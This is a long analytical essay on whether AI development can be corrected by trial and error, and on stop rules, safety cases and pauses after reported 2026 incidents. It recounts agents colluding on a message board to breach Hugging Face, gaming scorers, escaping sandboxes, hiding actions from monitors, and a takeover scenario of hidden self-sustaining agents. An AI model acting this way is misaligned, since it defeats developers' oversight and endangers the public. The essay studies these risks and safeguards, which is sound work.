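Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for expecting that there will be time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned the whole factory.

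Dangerous uses should spread most slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm. One example in the essay is a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

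Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old. A bigger weakness is the essay's assumption that the risks come mainly from deployment and that the speed of laboratory progress therefore matters much less. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so slow adoption could not protect the company.

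Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, conceded much of this. They wrote that they paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think that progress is continuous enough for people to respond. In their view, the incidents of 2026 support this, because the agents' misconduct became widely known while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

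They now want developers to put more effort into *control*, which means monitoring agents and limiting what those agents can do, whatever their aims. They expect this to achieve more than extra work on *alignment*, which means giving a system the right aims. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest in it.

Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly.

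### One attempt at the decisive step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the opposing argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Researchers usually master a difficult technology by failing many times, and he thinks they could make AI safe the same way if they had unlimited attempts. But he argues that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again, so developers need a method that works the first time they run a system that capable.

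Practice on weaker systems may not prepare developers for systems that could defeat them. A developer can correct a weak system that misbehaves, so a weak system that understands its position has a reason to behave well whatever its goals. That reason disappears once a system could defeat its developer. Developers can't safely test what such a system would do, because a fully realistic test would give it a real chance to take over, and even a small trial could cause the full catastrophe.

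The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He focuses on the first point, if there ever is one, at which AI systems could take power from humanity if they tried. Humanity would have only one chance to get past that point safely, but developers could learn a great deal beforehand. Carlsmith notes that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends humanity. Armed forces have nonetheless learned from false alarms and accidents with single nuclear weapons.

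Carlsmith also distinguishes between one AI system being able to take over alone and many being able to do so together. He thinks people could plausibly avoid giving a single system that much power, and should try to. If companies use capable agents throughout the economy, it would be harder to keep many systems from jointly having that much power. The attack on Hugging Face was a very limited example of joint action, since agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared their discoveries and achieved more than any of them would have alone.

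Yudkowsky may therefore be right that developers get only one attempt at the decisive step, and OpenAI may be right that they can learn from the earlier steps. If limits on each system's power make a takeover impossible, developers also get more attempts. But even if people survive the first dangerous system, the next one could still fail.

### Fixes that hide the fault

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that trial and error can fail even without a sudden jump. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. They do so by stopping the software from reporting errors, and customers have as many problems as before.

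Wentworth thinks developers do much the same when they train models on human feedback. People rate a model's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This corrects faults that the raters notice, but it also favours behaviour whose faults they overlook. In one experiment, an AI system meant to grasp a ball learned to hold its robot hand in front of the ball, which made it look to the human observer as if it had succeeded.

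Developers may also not know which problems to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works perfectly, and he shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. More tests of the generator would show only that it produces electricity. Leaded petrol was a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, and the harm to people took decades to appear.

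Wentworth argues that asking another AI system what to check would not help a developer who cannot judge the answer. He compares the developer to a medieval lord whose adviser warns him that his enemy's strange powder will explode. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge the warning, and if a second adviser says the powder is harmless, he cannot tell which of them is right.

Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who points out that a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to win Bob's vote, but not whether that vote will help create the society Bob wants.

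A reader objected that Wentworth treated trial and error as either working or failing, when it can work to varying degrees. The reader argued that human feedback may improve it enough for people to survive, even if the feedback hides some faults. Wentworth answered that companies would fix the easily noticed faults anyway, because their customers complain. He thought relying on trial and error for AGI would fail with probability close to 1. The reader replied that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth had used, thought the danger was far smaller.

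Whether trial and error can make AI safe is a matter of degree. Suppose a future system would have ten faults, each disastrous. Developers remove a fault in time only if a weaker system also has it, someone notices it there, and they correct it before building the stronger system.

| Chance of success at each stage | Share of faults removed | Chance of removing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 4% |
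| 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

The number of faults is invented, and the calculation assumes that the stages are independent. It shows that developers could remove most faults and still probably fail. It also shows why Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize control so strongly. If outside safeguards would contain a faulty system nine times in ten, the chance of avoiding disaster in the top row rises from 4% to about 90%. Yudkowsky would reply that a system capable enough to cause the disaster could probably defeat the safeguards too.

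### Do weaker systems fail in the same ways?

Some faults in weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. About ten years ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Researchers already knew about this tendency when the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to earn a good score without doing the task properly.

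They had much less warning of what it would lead to. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, so their record gave no sign that a later one would spend an hour looking for a way through. Secret cooperation between agents seems to have had a similar history. OpenAI believes it grew out of training other agents to work in teams, then spread to tasks in which agents were supposed to work alone. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed it.

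Mowshowitz warns that a new ability may make safeguards stop working at the same moment it makes failures far more dangerous. The long-running model is a mild example, since its persistence made the old test environment inadequate and an escape more likely to matter. OpenAI's 2025 post concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. That fairly summarizes the evidence from 2026, but it supports small steps less strongly than the rest of the post suggests.

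None of these incidents tests Yudkowsky's central claim. In every case the developer could still shut the agents down, so nobody has seen how a system behaves when its developer can no longer do that.

### Do failures stay visible?

The flattering version of GPT-4o fits both sides' predictions. Training on users' ratings helped cause the flattery, and the trials that measured users' approval made the new version look like an improvement, as Wentworth would expect. But complaints made the problem obvious within days of the release, as OpenAI would expect. People can recognise flattery, though they would have had more trouble recognising subtly wrong advice that sounded good.

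The agents in the July attack were easy to understand once somebody read their reasoning and their messages to each other, which were mostly in English. Some agents noted that they were probably exceeding their task. Yet OpenAI had not acted on the evidence available to it, and found out only afterwards that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the cheating.

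The agents' poor attempts to hide their tracks are less reassuring than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Agents that hide well are less likely to be discovered, so the known cases will make agents in general look worse at hiding than they are. The July agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, so their poor concealment is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden from people.

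OpenAI's planned remedies partly address Wentworth's worry that training will hide faults. The company wants to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. These rewards would give an agent an honest way to do well on an impossible task, instead of just a reason to hide its cheating. It is too early to tell how well they work.

### Does correction keep pace?

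The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 that required participants to respond quickly to a loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models. Events at OpenAI a year later supported this finding. An OpenAI agent left the first known note for other agents on 12 May 2026, asking for a missing file. OpenAI began stopping the runs 68 days later, on 19 July.

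OpenAI had learned some of the right lessons by then. On 20 July, it described its new safeguards for the long-running model and said that the model had been back in use for several weeks. During some of those weeks, the hacking tests were running without comparable protection. A forum post titled *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* points out that on 21 July, a day after presenting its safeguards as adequate, the company disclosed that it had switched off its deployment safeguards for the test behind the attack. The two announcements may not refer to exactly the same safeguards, but OpenAI later confirmed that neither its usual protections for customers nor its monitors of agents' reasoning had been running.

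This is good evidence that limited use can teach a developer something, but poor evidence that the developer will apply the lesson everywhere in time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the version available in July might have done worse.

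History gives some reason to think a bad scare can speed up correction. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the July attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The newsletter argues that this kind of accident helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks, and that people should even welcome such incidents. The United States did set up its first computer emergency response team within weeks of the worm. But the worm could only copy itself, and engineers could study it without worrying that it would adapt to them.

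In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) thinks companies have already corrected course. He says one big incident in July frightened them into supervising their agents, and there have been no big ones since. Whether that second claim is true depends on what counts as big. In October, agents that Trajectory Labs was testing kept getting back to Epoch AI's website. The damage was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but evidently not everyone who needed to isolate their test environments had learned to do so.

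### The last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, gave her personal view the week they published their report. She called the attack a major warning that might also be the last. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover.

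Cotra expects the next stage to be a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running on a developer's own computers. The agents could interfere with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. The developer would meanwhile hand over more of its work to those models, until the agents controlled the company and could influence governments that relied on its products. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within about six months, by the end of February 2027, but she does not predict a takeover by then.

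Her "halfway" is a judgement about how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were, which no existing scale can measure. The agents were nowhere near halfway to controlling a government. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that people first discussed this behaviour as a way round safeguards and now cite it as evidence that AI may become difficult to control. The claim about control needs more support than the claim about safeguards.

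Many security specialists attribute the attack mainly to carelessness. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree and think that known control methods would have prevented it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word hides managers' decisions and could give the company a defence.

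OpenAI's own figures largely support them. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The choice of tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Better safeguards and a way for agents to give up on a task might have prevented most of the trouble.

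Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why so many of them tried. Even a hundredfold reduction in the number that try might not be enough when agents share what they find. If 700 agents would otherwise have taken part, about seven still would, and one could be enough to find a weakness and tell the others.

Gyges argues that people can unplug a rogue AI, since it needs their electricity, hardware and maintenance. That is true of today's systems. In Cotra's scenario, though, the developer keeps paying for all three because it doesn't know about the hidden agents or has come to depend on them. OpenAI kept the July agents running for weeks without understanding what they were doing, although the agents weren't trying to hide from its staff.

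The carelessness of 2026 is therefore a reason for both hope and worry. Developers still have easy improvements to make, but they also missed unusually clear warnings. Warnings have continued since August, including the attempts on Epoch's website, so Cotra was wrong if she meant that no more of any kind would come. Her main concern was that later agents would hide better or that companies would play down what they found. A winter without visible incidents would not show that she was mistaken, because a successful hidden operation would not produce any either. To find one, developers would have to search their own systems using records that the agents could not have changed.

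## When to stop, and what to show before restarting

Finding a warning does little good if the work continues anyway, as it did at OpenAI on 27 June 2026. With a *stop rule*, an organisation makes as much of the decision to stop as it can before anything goes wrong.

### Deciding before the alarm

A stop rule specifies the trigger, who has the authority to act on it, what work must stop, and the conditions for restarting. The pharmacy's rule might require the duty manager to suspend the agent at every branch if the backup was the only barrier that prevented a loss. The agent would stay suspended until someone had found out why the other barriers failed and a second person had tested the repair.

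Without a rule set in advance, people decide whether to stop after a warning has appeared. By then they can easily see that stopping would idle computers and delay a release, while the accident it would prevent may never happen even if they continue. Whoever wants to stop usually has to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before the Challenger launch.

OpenAI has since reversed that burden of proof for its most serious alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents took about twelve hours to get from Hugging Face's stolen secrets to running their own commands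 there, so a pause within an hour of detection would have been soon enough if a monitor had been in place.

Following the rule takes extra computing and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If 200 false alarms a year each stopped a run for two hours, that run would lose nearly 17 days. Staff under pressure to avoid these delays may start dismissing alerts too readily, so someone should regularly recheck the dismissed ones.

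Developers also set triggers based on a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. These thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach was far less harmful than that, so developers also need triggers based on what their agents are doing.

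### OpenAI's three pauses

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Some of that work was still paused in mid-August.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause. Besides the breach, it cited early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it started the large run, but it did not say in the announcement what result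 would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August.

Twenty-three days later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the restart date as 1 October.

The tests before that restart were much tougher than anything OpenAI described in August. Teams of its own agents attacked the research environment, escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. A fix had been in Brotli's source code since February, but no new version had been released and nobody had known that the bug was a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI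 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That conclusion does not rule out routes that take more effort, and the July agents had put in a great deal of effort. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found, among other things, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

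Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Two models on hold in December

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks, but it also did things nobody had authorised. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so customers missed out on an improvement but lost nothing they already had. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI is holding back until it meets the company's safety standards.

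Anthropic delayed its next model earlier in development, before *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) adds that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

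| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Needed to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face breach | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Code execution by a limited route, once restored | Varied, some past mid-August | New security controls, checked case by case |
| OpenAI, August | The breach and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Better security and monitoring, more evidence of alignment |
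| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Attacks by OpenAI's agents on its own defences | 11 days | Repairs, and working monitors and shutdown systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Public release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its standards | Pretraining of the next model | Safety and security work | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

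In early December, OpenAI was training its frontier models again, now without live internet access. GPT-6.1 Astra had no announced release date, and Anthropic had not yet begun its next model.

The last column of the table is the weak one because in every case the company that wanted to resume also judged whether it was ready. The American agencies' October guidance accepts this arrangement. According to the National Law Review, the guidance tells organisations to start or resume only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk.

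### What a damaged reactor had to show

American nuclear plants operate under stop rules written into their licences. A licence may give the operator 72 hours to repair a failed emergency generator and require the reactor to shut down if the repair isn't finished by then. The operator can't avoid the shutdown by arguing that this particular failure is probably harmless.

Even these rules can fail when nobody can tell whether the trigger has occurred. In 2001 the NRC, the nuclear regulator, learned of cracks in the lids of several reactors and asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse in Ohio couldn't do a proper inspection without shutting down, and its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002. The licence forbade any leak through that part of the reactor, but nobody could confirm a leak while the plant was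 running. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise shutdown date of 16 February.

In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the extra weeks in large part because it wanted to spare the company money.

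The NRC handled the restart very differently, barring the plant from running again without its approval and setting up a panel with a checklist. FirstEnergy had to replace the lid, find out why its staff had missed years of warning signs, and hold the system at full pressure for a week to look for leaks. The work also turned up emergency pumps that debris could have damaged. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery, and the shutdown cost the company about $600 million.

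OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. It was shorter than FirstEnergy's shutdown partly because patching software takes less time than replacing a reactor lid. But FirstEnergy also had to convince the NRC, which judged the plant in public against a written checklist and could refuse a restart for as long as it liked. No outside body had that power over OpenAI's restart. An AI regulator couldn't simply borrow the NRC's checklist, because the NRC knows how to recognize a sound reactor lid, while there is no agreed test for a well-aligned model.

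### A safety case for the pharmacy

What a developer can produce instead is a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A very short one for the pharmacy's agent might run as follows:

- The claim is that for the next three months the agent will not permanently destroy live prescriptions while clearing out test data.
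- The evidence is that a tester used the agent's account to try every kind of delete command on the live database, and the server refused them all. Staff also restored last night's backup on a spare machine and compared 300 prescriptions with the originals, without finding an error.
- The case assumes that nobody widens the account's permissions, that the backup keeps running, that the agent cannot use any other account, and that the underlying model stays the same.
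- The strongest objection is that the agent might find somebody else's access key. PocketOS's agent did exactly that, and testing the agent's own account would not have revealed the danger.

The chain can answer the objection by removing every key from the files the agent can read and keeping the backup somewhere those keys don't work. If it can't do both, it has to make a smaller claim or keep the agent switched off.

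The assumptions also provide triggers for the stop rule. If the backup fails, the case no longer holds, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

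*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, gives the fullest account of how the process should work. The case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague outside the group that wrote it then drafts a dissent, looking for weaknesses and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert within its time limit. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

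These rules apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover use inside the company or release to customers. But OpenAI said in its November post that it now reviews safety before a model moves to either stage.

### A persuasive case for an unsafe aircraft

A developer can write a convincing safety case for a system that isn't safe. The Royal Air Force had such a case for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died.

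Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed this danger although the people preparing it had years to look for it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the work as finished with about two-fifths of the hazards still open. Haddon-Cave attributed the failure largely to a belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who think they know the answer tend to collect evidence for it, and missing tests can be hard to notice in a long document full of other tests.

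OpenAI's written dissent directly addresses this, since it assigns somebody to look for what is missing. The vetoes help less than you would expect from their number. Suppose three leaders would each overlook a given flaw 3 times in 10. If they judged independently, all three would overlook it only about 1 time in 37. But they would be reading the same document, working for the same company and facing the same competitors, so all three would probably overlook it much more often than that.

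An outside dissenter who could run their own tests would be better. Publishing the case would also help, since a reader at another company might recognise a false assumption. Some details would have to stay secret, because a list of a test environment's weak points would be useful to an attacker and possibly to the next agent.

### Why a developer may not stop alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that the company would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors continued. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually,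 with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

A small example illustrates Kaplan's argument. Suppose two developers each lose time worth 6 if they pause. A developer that pauses alone also loses customers worth 9 to the other. Each developer that carries on adds a 1% chance of a disaster in which both would lose 1,000, which is an expected loss of 10 apiece. The table gives one developer's expected loss.

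| | The rival pauses | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 6 | 25 |
| It carries on | 1 | 20 |

Each developer loses less by carrying on, whatever its rival does. Both therefore carry on and lose 20 each, when they could have paused together and lost 6 each.

Anthropic's new condition makes some sense in this example. A developer with a long lead would lose few customers during a short pause, and if that loss were below 4 instead of 9, the developer would lose less by pausing than by continuing, even if it paused alone. But a company can nearly always say its lead is too short. The example also leaves out the losses of everyone else the disaster would harm. If those losses are counted, both developers should pause, but neither has to bear them.

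The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop alone. OpenAI says its pause set it back against competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial" given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors didn't seem to mind much, as Anthropic's shares rose by more than 8% on the day he announced the pause. But one day's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, is weak evidence.

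### Pacing the frontier

Amodei wants part of this decision to be set by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, he argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. He proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and agree on a pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

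In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. His proposals for Congress include risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, and auditors with the same access as employees. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

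The most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them.

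Such a wait is useful only if people learn enough before it ends. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 72 to notice the false police tip. A 14-day wait would have ended before either discovery, and a 60-day wait would have been long enough only for the Medicare breach. Amodei would sensibly let a qualified agency extend the period, but whether that helps depends on what the agency asks to see.

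Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, with nobody checking the officials who could switch off a model. He also expects the largest developers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Davis-Besse partly supports his first point, because the NRC gave way to a company's concerns about cost. But an inspector general uncovered this and published the findings, and no comparable official could investigate OpenAI's decision of 27 June. The danger to newcomers would depend on where Congress set the threshold, and rules that apply only to frontier developers would not cover most start-ups.

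Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the plan is much too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei's reply that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A safety case is supposed to establish that second belief, so Casar is entitled to ask what happens if nobody can write an honest one. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but the February policy makes that promise harder to rely on.

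Foreign competition is the hardest objection to either plan. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so one 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and a half of it if Chinese developers didn't wait too. He proposes widening the lead with stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. That might allow one or two waits, but a wait for every new generation of models would probably need China's agreement as well.

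*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. OpenAI published its own plan within hours. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared capability thresholds, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses one. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI did not say who would enforce this.

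OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A developer close to a threshold would have an incentive to measure itself generously, so the regulator or an independent laboratory would need to run the measurement.
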